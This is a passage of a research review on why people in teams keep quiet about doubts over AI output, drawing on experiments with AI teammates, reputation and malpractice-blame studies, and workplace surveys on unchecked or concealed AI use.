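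In an experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that people who shared an AI made more varied errors, and so were more useful as a check on one another, although a shared AI might be expected to make them more alike. The researchers combined participants' separate diagnoses into artificial committees of three, which voted without meeting. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and committees 70.5%. If people's errors had been independent, the committees would have reached 75.6%. When participants had AI help during the task, they were also more accurate, and committees gained more from combining their answers. Perhaps the AI corrected the mistakes that most people made, leaving the more individual ones. If committee members had discussed the cases, they might have talked one another out of those differences.

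Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. A researcher could repeat Chiang and colleagues' experiment with both puzzles and judgments about defendants, and have members of half the groups privately write down their answers before seeing the AI's. That would show whether checkable answers or private records matter more, and how many people disagreed with the AI but never told the group.

There is even less evidence from real teams. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in which child-protection workers used an algorithm, suggests that making decisions in teams may have contributed to the tool's success. But teams made every decision, so the researchers could only compare days when more people were present with days when fewer were.

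One result hints at how often people leave a disagreement with an AI undiscussed. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* reports an experiment in which people answered questions, saw a language model's answer to many of them and could discuss it. Based on the paper's figures, a person's first answer differed from the model's in about 530 cases. Roughly a third of these led to no discussion that met the researchers' criteria. Some of those people may have seen at once that the model was right, and others may have been sure that it was wrong and seen no point in arguing with it.

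## Experiments on conversation: how an AI member changes who speaks

A team may not discuss a disagreement with an AI because of how the conversation runs. If a chatbot keeps posting long messages, the analyst may never get a chance to bring up her debt figure. Some researchers therefore add an AI to a team as a member and study what people say as well as what they decide.

A transcript can show that people talk less or respond less to one another, but silence here means withholding a doubt. The analyst's team might exchange only three messages and still raise the debt, if one of them is "The debt is $400 million". Or it might chat for an hour while she comments on everything except the debt. None of the experiments below could detect a withheld doubt, because the researchers did not record members' doubts about AI output beforehand.

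### Measuring who responds to whom

Two of the main studies use a method set out in *Group Communication Analysis* (2018). Software turns each chat message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, based on which words tend to occur together in a large collection of texts. The similarity of two messages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical messages and about 0 for messages unrelated in meaning.

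Responsivity is how closely a person's messages resemble what others wrote shortly before. To score Ana's responsivity to Ben, the software finds every message of hers that comes directly after one of his and averages the similarities. It does the same for messages two places after his, and so on up to a window of w messages:

responsivity of Ana to Ben = (ξ(1) + ξ(2) + … + ξ(w)) / w

where ξ(τ) is the average similarity between Ben's messages and those that Ana wrote τ places later. Suppose w is 2, and the averages are 0.4 and 0.2. Ana's responsivity to Ben is then 0.3. If her responsivity to Cara is 0.1, her overall responsivity is 0.2.

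A member's social impact is the average of the other members' responsivity to that member. If Ben's responsivity to Ana is 0.5 and Cara's is 0.3, Ana's social impact is 0.4.

These scores show whether people respond to a topic, not whether they agree. "The debt is $400 million, not $40 million" closely resembles the message it contradicts, because the method gives little weight to very common words, probably including "not". Someone who disputes a figure therefore scores as responsive, and so does someone who doubts it but plays along. Low social impact is a little more informative. If the analyst mentions the $400 million and her colleagues change the subject, their next messages won't resemble hers. But that would be a case of colleagues ignoring a doubt she voiced, rather than of her withholding it.

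### Two students and an AI

Nia Nixon of the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues applied this method in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). The management consultant Scott Graffius describes the experiment in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026). Sixteen teams had two undergraduates and an AI, and 17 had three undergraduates. Each team spent 18 minutes in a text chat, under random nicknames, discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's less capable models, with a fixed persona called "Clever Lamarr".

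The AI talked more than anyone else and stuck most closely to what it had already said. Its messages contained the least new information and the least meaning per word. Students in the AI teams were less responsive to one another and had less social impact than students in all-human teams, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. These effects appeared early in the conversation. Students felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

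Graffius accepts these findings but thinks the title overstates what one short task with one talkative AI can show. He also points out that the researchers never varied how much the AI dominated, so they can't conclude that its dominance made students feel less valued. Perhaps the AI talked more in teams whose students already had little to say to each other.

A repetitive AI could keep doubts out of a discussion by taking up time, without intimidating anyone. In hidden profile tasks, groups already discuss facts that everyone knows at the expense of facts that only one person holds. Every message that repeats the obvious leaves less of the 18-minute discussion for anything else. This is speculation, because the experiment had no hidden facts to count and no strong measure of decision quality.

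### One human fewer

The AI teams differed from the others both in having an AI and in having one fewer human. A student with one human teammate may feel less belonging than a student with two, whatever the AI does. The researchers used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but these can't remove the effect of having one fewer human teammate.

When an AI joins a group, students' messages follow one another less often, but this alone generally doesn't lower the responsivity score. If three students write equally often and in random order, the message just before one of Ana's comes from another student two thirds of the time. If an AI writes 40% of the messages and Ana and one other student write 30% each, that figure drops to 30%. The score is an average over the pairs of messages that exist, so having fewer pairs doesn't lower it unless two people have no pairs at a given distance,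 which the method scores as zero.

Adding teams of two students without an AI would show how much of the effect comes from losing a teammate. Another useful comparison would be a team of three in which one student is told to write as much and as repetitively as the AI did, because people may simply dislike sharing a chat with someone who does that.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory had the same flaw but a different result. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 teams of two students and a GPT-4 agent with 37 teams of three students. The teams ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a frozen wilderness. Students' responsivity averaged 0.092 with the AI and 0.080 without it, and their social impact averaged 0.09 and 0.08. Both differences could easily be chance, so having one fewer human doesn't always lower the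 scores. However, these figures appear to include students' responses to the AI, while the 2026 result is about their responses to each other. Students could have answered the AI more and each other less without changing the total.

Choi and colleagues also read the transcripts. The AI's messages were about three times as long as the students', and it kept asking for agreement. Students often gave short, passive, affirming replies. Once they had worked out which teammate was the AI, they used it as a "secretary" that could repeat or reorder the list. They also asked it to confirm their judgements, and increasingly deferred to it. A one-word "yes" might hide a doubt, or might equally come from someone who has stopped thinking about the question.

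Other experiments found less talk, or less of some kinds of talk. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI pilot talked less often and more briefly than all-human teams. When the task got harder, the all-human teams talked slightly more and the teams with an AI talked less. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people who recognised that their partner was an AI wrote more about the task and less about anything personal. A personal message like "had to grab coffee" contains no information about the task, but leaving it out may reduce the goodwill that makes later criticism easier to take. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, human-only teams reported more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas. These reports are more relevant to whether doubts get a hearing than the amount of talk is, but they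 are impressions of the discussion and don't show how many ideas people kept back.

### Taking up the AI's words and focus

An AI can also influence what people talk about. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether this happens even when people distrust the AI. Twenty teams of three or four people, 69 in all, met by video call and had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests by working out which pattern of gems and symbols went with each curse. Every few minutes, a voice assistant called the "Puzzle Master" played a recorded clue.

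The assistant gave half of the teams helpful clues and the other half clues that were irrelevant or wrong. For example, the unhelpful assistant said that the "octopus" curse depended on the size of the gems, when it actually depended on whether they were touching. The voice was either a professional actor's or obviously robotic, which made four conditions with five teams each.

The puzzle had no standard vocabulary, so the researchers could track whether a team that had been saying "sword" switched to the assistant's word, "duel". They compared the change in wording after each clue with changes in the words for things the clue hadn't mentioned. The table adds up their estimates for the five curses.

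| Assistant | Change in the share of mentions using its word |
|---|---|
| Human voice, helpful | +15 points |
| Human voice, unhelpful | +11 points |
| Robotic voice, helpful | +6 points |
| Robotic voice, unhelpful | −1 point |

The gap between the two human-voiced assistants could be due to chance. Riedl and colleagues write that unhelpful assistants did not affect teams' words for the curses, but their estimates clearly support this only for the robotic voice. For less important words, such as "gem", teams with an unhelpful assistant moved towards its vocabulary, while teams with a helpful one moved away from its vocabulary. The researchers interpret this as unconscious influence, since people may guard against a bad adviser only on points that matter. Other explanations are possible because the study compared so few words.

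The effect on attention was more consistent. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even in the unhelpful conditions, where people rated it as less trustworthy and less intelligent. Across all conditions, 77% of participants disagreed that it was part of their team. Talking about a clue doesn't mean believing it, since a team has to discuss gem sizes to find out that they are irrelevant. The harm is that the team loses time it could have spent discussing something else. In the analyst's meeting, a chatbot's page that is mostly about revenue could keep the team talking about revenue even if everyone has a low opinion of the chatbot.

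Members of one team with the unhelpful, human-sounding assistant twice questioned its clues. The team had called the gems "diamonds" seven times, but switched to "gems" after the first clue. When the second clue contradicted a pattern the team had begun to see, one member suggested that the clues might be there to mislead them. Another replied, "We have to trust the Puzzle Master." After the fourth clue, a member again said the clues might not be helpful. The team ran out of time before solving the puzzle.

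In that exchange, a team member spoke up with a correct doubt, a colleague dismissed it, and the doubt came up again ten minutes later. The dismissal was understandable, because the experimenters had introduced the assistant as a source of hints and hadn't said that some teams would get bad ones. An employer who installs a chatbot and tells staff it will help them endorses it in a similar way.

In a companion experiment, participants kept using the AI's words after they had stopped working with it. Ninety-seven people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either formal or warm. Each person then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer. On average, each utterance contained 3.00 words that the person's own version of ChatGPT had used and 2.79 that the other version had used, a difference of about one word in every five utterances.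 The effect is real but small, and adopting a chatbot's words, such as "regarding," is very different from accepting its figures.

### Teammates that encourage or contradict

If members keep quiet because nobody else objects, a team could add an AI that does. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a supportive AI teammate, which encouraged people and looked for consensus, and a contrarian one, which questioned assumptions and argued back. The 905 participants did not know that any teammate might be an AI. They chatted under pseudonyms for ten minutes in groups of three. The groups ranked survival items, discussed whom a driverless car should protect, or invented a film plot. Some groups were all human, some had one AI, and some had two AIs and a single human, which was the case for 266 participants.

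People were poor at telling which teammates were AIs. Contrarian AIs lowered both discussion quality and psychological safety, the sense that one can take a risk such as raising a doubt. Supportive AIs improved the discussion but did not change psychological safety. The effects remained after the researchers controlled for how well each person spotted the AIs.

This is compatible with the finding that a single dissenting AI adviser makes people less likely to give up their own answer, because that adviser sided with people who doubted the majority. A contrarian teammate argues with whatever the group is inclined to think, including the doubters' own suggestions. People who hear a lot of disagreement may come to expect it in response to their next remark.

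The results are weaker evidence about silence than the term "psychological safety" suggests, because participants filled in the questionnaire after ten minutes with strangers and nobody counted how many had held something back. Raters scored the discussions from group transcripts that included the AIs' messages, so a supportive AI may have raised the score partly by writing good messages. Still, a contrarian AI has yet to show much benefit in this kind of discussion. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) scored how well speakers in moral discussions supported their claims, and found averages of 0.86 with a supportive AI, 0.77 with a contrarian one and 0.76 without AI.

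*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams with an AI teammate over five weeks. In nine teams the AI challenged quick agreement, and in eight it invited quieter members to contribute. Students rated the inviting AI as less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet teams with the inviting AI rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end. These ratings were based on three questions, one of which was about whether members had addressed disagreements.

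The inviting AI may have gradually encouraged people to speak, or the students may have bonded over how irritating it was, since the teams that found their AI least helpful improved the most. Because every team had an AI, the study can't show whether the costs found in an 18-minute session would fade, but it does suggest that 18 minutes is too short to judge.

### When an AI is easier to criticise

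Some evidence suggests, however, that an AI member can make dissent easier. Participants in a 2025 study found it easier to criticise a flawed contribution from an AI than one from a colleague. An AI has no feelings to hurt and no promotion to lose, and it won't remember the criticism the following week. In one of Choi and colleagues' teams, a student celebrated the final list by typing "fire", and the AI explained that fire can't burn on the moon. The students immediately corrected it and laughed, though they might have let a shy classmate's misunderstanding pass.

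In the five-week study, Nixon and colleagues found that students' replies to the AI contained much less assent (words such as "yes" and "okay") than their replies to each other. This fits the idea that people feel less need to be agreeable with a machine, but less assent doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement. Some of the AI's messages were what-if questions, which people rarely answer with "yes". In contrast, the AI in the survival tasks kept asking for agreement and usually got it.

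How readily people correct an AI probably depends on what they take it to be. *The New Social Image* (2026) reports that participants often saw a competent AI that took the initiative as a boss who overshadowed the human team leader. They saw an AI that took the initiative but made mistakes as a junior colleague who was still learning and needed constant correction. People correct juniors all the time and are more careful about contradicting bosses. If they treat AI the same way, they will find it harder to disagree with an AI that is usually right than with one that is often wrong, whose work everybody is checking anyway. A team is then most likely to miss the rare errors of the AI that is usually right.

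The voice may matter for a similar reason. In the treasure puzzle, people who heard the unhelpful robotic assistant seemed the most united, judging by their use of words like "we". People who heard the unhelpful human-sounding assistant rarely said "we". Riedl and colleagues suggest that people can easily treat an obvious machine as an outsider and unite against it, and that a human voice makes this harder. Each condition had five teams, so a few talkative people could have produced the pattern.

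The advantage of criticising a machine shrinks once a person vouches for its output. Suppose a colleague asked the chatbot for the summary, pasted it into his slides and is now presenting it. The analyst can say that the chatbot got the debt wrong, which lets him save face, but everyone in the room will understand that he didn't check it. If he has presented the page as his own work, she can't blame the chatbot. The experiments on AI teammates don't cover this situation, because the AI posts its own messages and nobody has vouched for them. A researcher could test it by showing teams the same flawed summary directly from an AI, from a colleague who says that an AI wrote it, and from a colleague who doesn't mention AI.

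Concern for colleagues could also affect a discussion about AI that no AI takes part in. In *Better Together?* (not the child-protection study of the same name), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied 43 people, 12 working alone and the rest in eight focus groups. Participants read explanations of an algorithm that scores Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work, and decided whether the public employment agency should deploy it. The explanations helped the groups find arguments for and against the system. People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but missed having others to exchange views with. The researchers mention groupthink, in which a group puts harmony ahead of real argument, as a possible drawback of public deliberation in general.

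A member of such a group who kept quiet for the sake of harmony would be withholding an objection to deploying the system at all, rather than to a particular score she thought was wrong. Whether to deploy a system is partly a question of values, so a member can give way without thinking that she has let an error through, whereas a wrong score has a right answer that someone may be able to look up. The designers of the Austrian system did plan for disagreement with single scores. Job counsellors could override a score but had to give a reason, while accepting it required none.

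## Experiments on reputation and blame: what it costs to follow or reject AI

If a job counsellor overrides an AI score and records her reasons, a manager can question her decision if the job-seeker does badly, whereas nobody is likely to question a colleague who accepted the score. But a counsellor who accepts every score may seem to add nothing. Models of reputation allow for both worries but don't predict which is stronger. Researchers have tried to find out by varying what an observer can see, and by asking people to judge someone whose decision turned out badly.

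Most of these experiments measure how often people switch to an AI's answer, or how others rate someone who did. Only one estimates how often people stay silent, and it did not involve AI.

### Correcting a partner

In *Overriding in Teams*, Guo and Recalde (2021) had 254 students at the University of Melbourne answer multiple-choice general knowledge questions in pairs. On each question, one student answered first, and the other saw that answer and could replace it. Each earned $3 if the pair's final answer was right. After every question, both learned whose answer had counted, but never whether it was correct.

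Ninety-four of the students didn't know who their partner was. The other 160 saw a photograph of their partner, who also saw theirs. All of them had earlier reported in private how likely they thought each option was to be right, so the researchers could tell when the second student disagreed with the first, which happened about half the time. Anonymous students replaced their partner's answer on 25.2% of questions, and those who saw photographs did so on 16.7%. When the second student initially disagreed, the photographs lowered the rate of replacement by 13.7 percentage points, or 31%.

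A student who leaves an answer alone may have found it persuasive. To check this, the researchers added a task in which students saw their partner's answer and then reported their beliefs again instead of deciding whether to replace it. They then compared students who got the same question in the two tasks to estimate how often people would have overridden the answer if they had cared only about the money. Anonymous students overrode 7.1 percentage points less often than their beliefs implied, a difference that could be due to chance. With photographs, the gap was 18.7 points larger. On these figures, the beliefs of students with photographs implied replacing the answer in about 56% of disagreements, but they did so in only about 30%, which means they kept quiet about nearly half of the doubts they still had after seeing their partner's answer.

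That estimate is rough, because the extra gap was only marginally significant once Guo and Recalde controlled for the size of the disagreement, earlier rounds and attitudes to risk. The estimate also describes the students as a group, so it can't show which of them held back.

The students had little to fear from speaking. The partner couldn't argue, the second student had the final say, and both gained from a right answer. In the decision rule h × g × V > c, the chance of being heard (h) was 1, so the discomfort of correcting someone who would know about it (c) presumably kept them quiet. A student who thought her own answer had a 50% chance of being right and her partner's had 30% lowered expected earnings by 60 cents for each of them by staying quiet.

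Men and women overrode their partners' answers at similar rates. There is weaker evidence that the partner's gender mattered. Students with photographs replaced women's answers 18.9% of the time and men's 14.2%. This difference could be due to chance, but it became clearer when the researchers looked only at disagreements and adjusted for the students' characteristics. If this carries over to AI, people may find it harder to question a chatbot's output when a man presents it.

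Pairs were right 11 percentage points more often when the second student overrode than when they did not. Even so, Guo and Recalde estimate that the missing overrides would not have significantly improved the pairs' results. The questions were so hard that students' preferred answers were right 38% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Many of the doubts they withheld were therefore of little use, though a doubt from someone who has read the annual report would be more useful.

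### Being seen to rely on AI

When an answer comes from an AI and no colleague has endorsed it, the social pressure may run the other way.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". Workers chose a category, saw an AI's answer and could then switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. Their own first choices were right about 55% of the time. Some would get a second job at double pay, based partly on a score from a human resources (HR) specialist. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

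Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. On images where they had disagreed with the AI, the rate fell from 64% to 56%, and their final accuracy across all images fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They lost about as much accuracy as they would have by ignoring some of the AI's answers at random, so they had not become better at spotting its mistakes.

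This happened even though the workers knew that the specialist was supposed to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. Some workers also learned that the specialist had heard about their strong track record, but this made no difference. Several said the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

Almog tested what participants feared by letting them choose a sentence for their public feedback that praised their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Only 11.9% chose confidence when the feedback would not mention how much they had relied on AI, compared with 25.8% when they expected it to.

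Their fears had some basis. When Almog rehired some of the workers and had them rate one another, they marked down three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, although their pay depended only on accuracy. Each switch therefore lowered a rating a little over a third as much as a wrong answer did. But when the specialist was watching, workers lost about 0.6 of a right answer for each switch they gave up (2.7 / 4.3). If the specialist judged as the workers did, they would have been rated higher if they had followed the AI more often.

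A companion experiment removed the career incentive. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did the same task online and then joined a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the researcher would also compare their use of the AI with the average. They switched their answers on 39.5% of images, compared with 44% for the others, and their accuracy was 78.2% instead of 80.9%. The effect appeared almost entirely among non-white participants, but there were only about 40 of them in each condition, and Almog treats this analysis as exploratory.

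People also lose standing when others learn they have used AI at all. Almog cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians saw peers who relied on generative AI as less clinically skilled, and an experiment by Reif and colleagues that found penalties for AI users at work. Research by Ling and colleagues suggests that people understate their AI use even in a university survey. If they do the same at work, their teammates can't tell who reached the chatbot's answer independently.

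### When colleagues already use AI

The stigma should fade where using AI is normal. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who needs help with a market analysis. Participants read whether colleagues or a manager usually asked a senior analyst or an AI tool, and which of the two the employee chose. In every version the client disliked the report, and participants rated the employee's regret from 1 to 5.

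| What the employee used | Others usually ask an analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Senior analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |

A norm of using AI reduced people's regret when they had asked AI and failed, but it barely increased their regret when they had asked a human instead. Whether the norm came from colleagues or a manager made no significant difference. Participants were judging whom to ask for help, not whether to contradict an answer that the AI had already given. Still, the result suggests that an office can make using its chatbot acceptable without making it embarrassing to check with a person.

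Norms can also change what people do. Kornowicz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Alexander and colleagues in which people were more likely to adopt an algorithm after seeing others use it than after learning how accurate it was. That is worrying for a team whose chatbot is popular and often wrong. They also cite work by Bogard and Shu in which a norm in favour of algorithms reversed people's aversion to them. In Kornowicz and colleagues' own experiment, the norm only weakened that aversion.

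Clients and patients may have different norms from coworkers. According to Kornowicz and colleagues, earlier research found that patients trusted physicians who used computer-aided diagnosis less than those who consulted colleagues or decided alone. Mock jurors have been kinder to doctors who rely on AI, at least after something has gone wrong.

### How mock jurors and physicians judge a doctor

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a malpractice case. An AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating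 means less risk of liability.

Harm always followed the doctor's decision, so a doctor who accepted the AI's advice had followed wrong advice, and Tobia and colleagues treat a doctor who refused it as having rejected correct advice.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants, German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings from both papers, arranged by the dose the patient received.

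| Who judged | Followed wrong advice, standard dose | Rejected right advice, standard dose | Followed wrong advice, nonstandard dose | Rejected right advice, nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 sample, doctors were rated 1.22 points higher when they gave the dose the AI had recommended, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. The patient received the same drug and suffered harm whether or not the AI had recommended the dose. Giving the standard dose raised ratings by less, 0.68 points. Doctors who followed the AI's advice to give a nonstandard dose were therefore rated higher than those who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose.

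Three years later the pattern among Americans was the same, but the AI's backing added only 0.42 points. Public attitudes may have changed, but the two studies also recruited and screened people differently. Among German adults, the AI's backing added 0.30 points for the standard dose and a negligible 0.07 for the nonstandard one. German physicians were more lenient overall, and the AI's backing added 0.76 points for a nonstandard dose and 0.24 for a standard one, though the smaller figure could be due to chance. Physicians therefore gave the AI most weight when a colleague had departed from normal practice, which is when a doctor would most want an expert's support.

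Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had missed something on a scan and decided whether the radiologists were liable. These decisions are closer to a verdict than ratings of reasonableness are. In one case, a radiologist failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of people found the radiologist liable when the case didn't mention AI, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

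Mock jurors were about 25 percentage points more likely to side with the patient when the AI caught a bleed that the radiologist missed than when the AI missed it too. When both missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

A radiologist can also reduce the blame by changing how she works. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports an experiment in which 282 people acted as jurors. In both versions of the case, an AI flagged a scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75% said she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The versions differ in the number of readings and in whether she formed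 a view before seeing the AI's, so the experiment can't show which difference reduced the blame.

Fear of liability may also fade with experience. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it.

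### Which action the penalties favour

The next table sorts the main results by whether the person followed the AI and whether the AI was right. The figures for the image job are based on workers' ratings of one another, where a right answer is worth 1 point and switching to the AI's answer lowers the rating by about a third of a point. The chemotherapy figures are from the 2020 sample, with the standard dose first.

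| Outcome | Image job (credit per image) | Chemotherapy case (rating out of 7) | Missed brain bleed (share siding with patient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed AI, AI right | 0.67 | No harm, so no case | No missed bleed, so no case |
| Followed AI, AI wrong | −0.33 | 5.77 or 5.09 | 50% |
| Rejected AI, AI right | 0 | 4.55 or 3.87 | Nearly 75% |
| Rejected AI, AI wrong | 1 if the worker was right | No harm, so no case | No missed bleed, so no case |
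| Penalties favour | Rejecting | Following | Following a warning |

In the image job, a worker who wants a good rating should follow the AI only if its chance of being right is at least 33 percentage points higher than her own. If she thinks the AI has an 80% chance and she has 15%, she should switch to its answer. If she thinks the chances are 60% and 35%, she should keep her own answer, even though it is probably wrong.

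In the chemotherapy case, by contrast, avoiding blame favors following the AI. Suppose a doctor wants only to limit blame, and counts each rating point below 7 as one unit of it. If the AI recommends the standard dose, she receives 1.23 units for accepting the advice when it is wrong and 3.13 for rejecting it when it is right. She should therefore accept whenever the AI has more than a 28% chance of being right (1.23 / (1.23 + 3.13)). For nonstandard advice, her threshold is 44%. A doctor who cared only about avoiding harm would use a threshold of 50%. With the 2023 American ratings, the blame-avoiding doctor's thresholds rise to 41% for standard advice and 48% for nonstandard advice, so the pressure to defer is now fairly weak, particularly when the advice is nonstandard.

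The brain scan results suggest that a radiologist who dismisses an AI's correct warning risks a lawsuit, but the experiment didn't measure how people would judge one who accepted a false alarm. Agreeing with an AI that finds nothing gives a radiologist little protection, because half of the mock jurors still blamed one who missed a bleed that the AI also missed. A radiologist who suspects a bleed that the AI hasn't found therefore has a legal reason to say so.

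The same person can face pressure both to reject AI and to follow it, because observers see different things. Almog's evaluators saw a total for 50 images, so no single mistake mattered, and frequent switching to the AI's answer looked like a lack of confidence. Mock jurors saw one decision that had already ended badly, with the AI's correct advice on record. Judges who use algorithms may face both pressures. Almog suggests that colleagues may think less of a judge who seldom departs from the algorithm, but he also cites research by Alex Albright suggesting that its recommendations can protect judges from blame for visible mistakes.

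Someone who risks her reputation by following the AI and risks blame by rejecting it could protect herself by overriding it on small matters, where doing so carries little risk, and deferring on decisions that might lead to an inquiry. Nobody has tested whether people do this. If they do, a manager who looked only at how often staff override the AI would be reassured, even though staff were keeping their most important doubts to themselves.

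A meeting adds the discomfort that Guo and Recalde measured. If the analyst corrects the $40 million on a colleague's slide and turns out to be wrong, everyone will remember that the right number was on the screen. If she endorses it aloud, she may seem to rely on the chatbot. If she says nothing, she avoids all of this, and she shares the blame with everyone else in the room if the investment fails. The experiments on AI did not include the option of staying silent, because each worker had to submit an answer and each fictional doctor had to choose a treatment.

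## Surveys and workplace observation: what staff report and researchers see

Researchers can survey staff or watch them at work to find out how often people in real meetings keep doubts about AI output to themselves. Staff can report doubts they never voiced, though they may have forgotten them or be unwilling to admit them. An observer can see who speaks but can't detect an unvoiced doubt. Most of the studies below therefore measure something related to silence about AI output, such as unchecked use of AI, fear of reporting harm, or silence about problems of any kind.

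### "AI-induced silence"

A short conference paper by Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), *Exploring the Antecedents and Consequences of AI-Induced Silence*, comes closest to the subject. They use "AI-induced silence" to mean that people contribute less when output from generative AI enters a team's discussion. They propose that it increases with evaluation apprehension (worry about how others will judge what one says), a climate of silence, and "cognitive congruence", presumably how closely the AI's output matches a member's own thinking. They expect these effects to be stronger where people have "domesticated" generative AI (roughly, made it part of their routine). They also expect AI-induced silence to go with less willingness to share knowledge and more apathy about the task.

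All of these are hypotheses. The abstract describes a survey of professionals who have taken part in such discussions but gives no results.

The definition covers more than withheld doubts. Congruence could also make the analyst quiet, because she has little to add if the chatbot's page matches what she read in the annual report. Evaluation apprehension and a climate of silence could keep her from voicing a real doubt. A survey that measures only how much people spoke would mix the two cases. Respondents would also have to report whether they disagreed with the output at the time.

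The prediction about domestication could easily be wrong. Some of the British radiologists who used chest X-ray software grew more willing to override it with experience. People may question a tool less as they get used to it, but they can also learn where it fails.

### Unchecked and concealed use

There is far more data on what people do with AI output before it reaches a meeting. For the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. About two thirds had jobs. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped to pay for the survey, and the university's researchers ran it independently. These are some of the answers from employees who use AI:

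| At work, how often have you… | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Put in less effort because you could rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Used AI instead of involving other people | 30% | 22% | 48% |

The report's headline figure is that 66% have relied on AI output without evaluating it. That includes the 24% who said they rarely do so, and it counts someone who skipped one check the same as someone who never checks. Asked separately, about half of employees said they engage critically with AI most or all of the time, for instance by verifying output before they use it. The two results are compatible, since a person can check most output and still use some without checking it.

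The figure for mistakes has the opposite problem, because people can report only the mistakes that somebody has discovered.

None of these questions measures silence. Someone who relies on output without evaluating it usually has no doubt to withhold. Failing to evaluate output is the first of the five steps at which an error can survive. The last row of the table is still relevant, because people who ask a chatbot instead of a colleague lose someone who might have doubted the answer.

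The survey also found that 57% of employees had used AI in non-transparent ways, such as presenting AI-generated content as their own or avoiding saying that they had used it. This makes it harder for colleagues to disagree. If the analyst doesn't know that the debt figure came from a chatbot, she has to assume that the person presenting it read the annual report and got a different number from hers.

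The University of Melbourne and KPMG report warns that people may have under-reported such behaviour even though the survey was anonymous. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of knowledge workers, supports that worry. Its participants were uneasy about sharing their opinions and experiences of generative AI with people who might judge them, even when they could see that its use was common. The paper cites research in which people's reports of their own use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's.

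In the KPMG survey, 47% of employees said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, and 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. Concealment may not explain the whole gap, because many people can notice the same person's misuse. If one person in an office of ten misuses AI in plain view and everyone answers truthfully, 10% of staff would admit to misuse and 90% could say they had seen it.

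The unease about sharing experiences of AI bears more directly on dissent than hidden use does. To warn colleagues about a chatbot's error, the person who caught it has to reveal that she was using it. If she keeps quiet to protect her reputation, no one voices any disagreement, and her colleagues go on trusting the tool for work it does badly.

In the KPMG survey, 53% of employees were willing to trust AI at work, by relying on its output or by sharing data with it. If teams of five were drawn at random from these employees, only 4% would consist entirely of people who trust AI (0.53 to the fifth power). Even in India and Nigeria, where 81% trust AI at work, the figure would be 35%. Members of real teams are more alike than people drawn at random, and being wary of AI in general is different from doubting a particular number. Still, it seems unlikely that most silent teams are silent because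 everyone in them trusts AI. These answers can't reveal pluralistic ignorance, because they cover only people's own trust.

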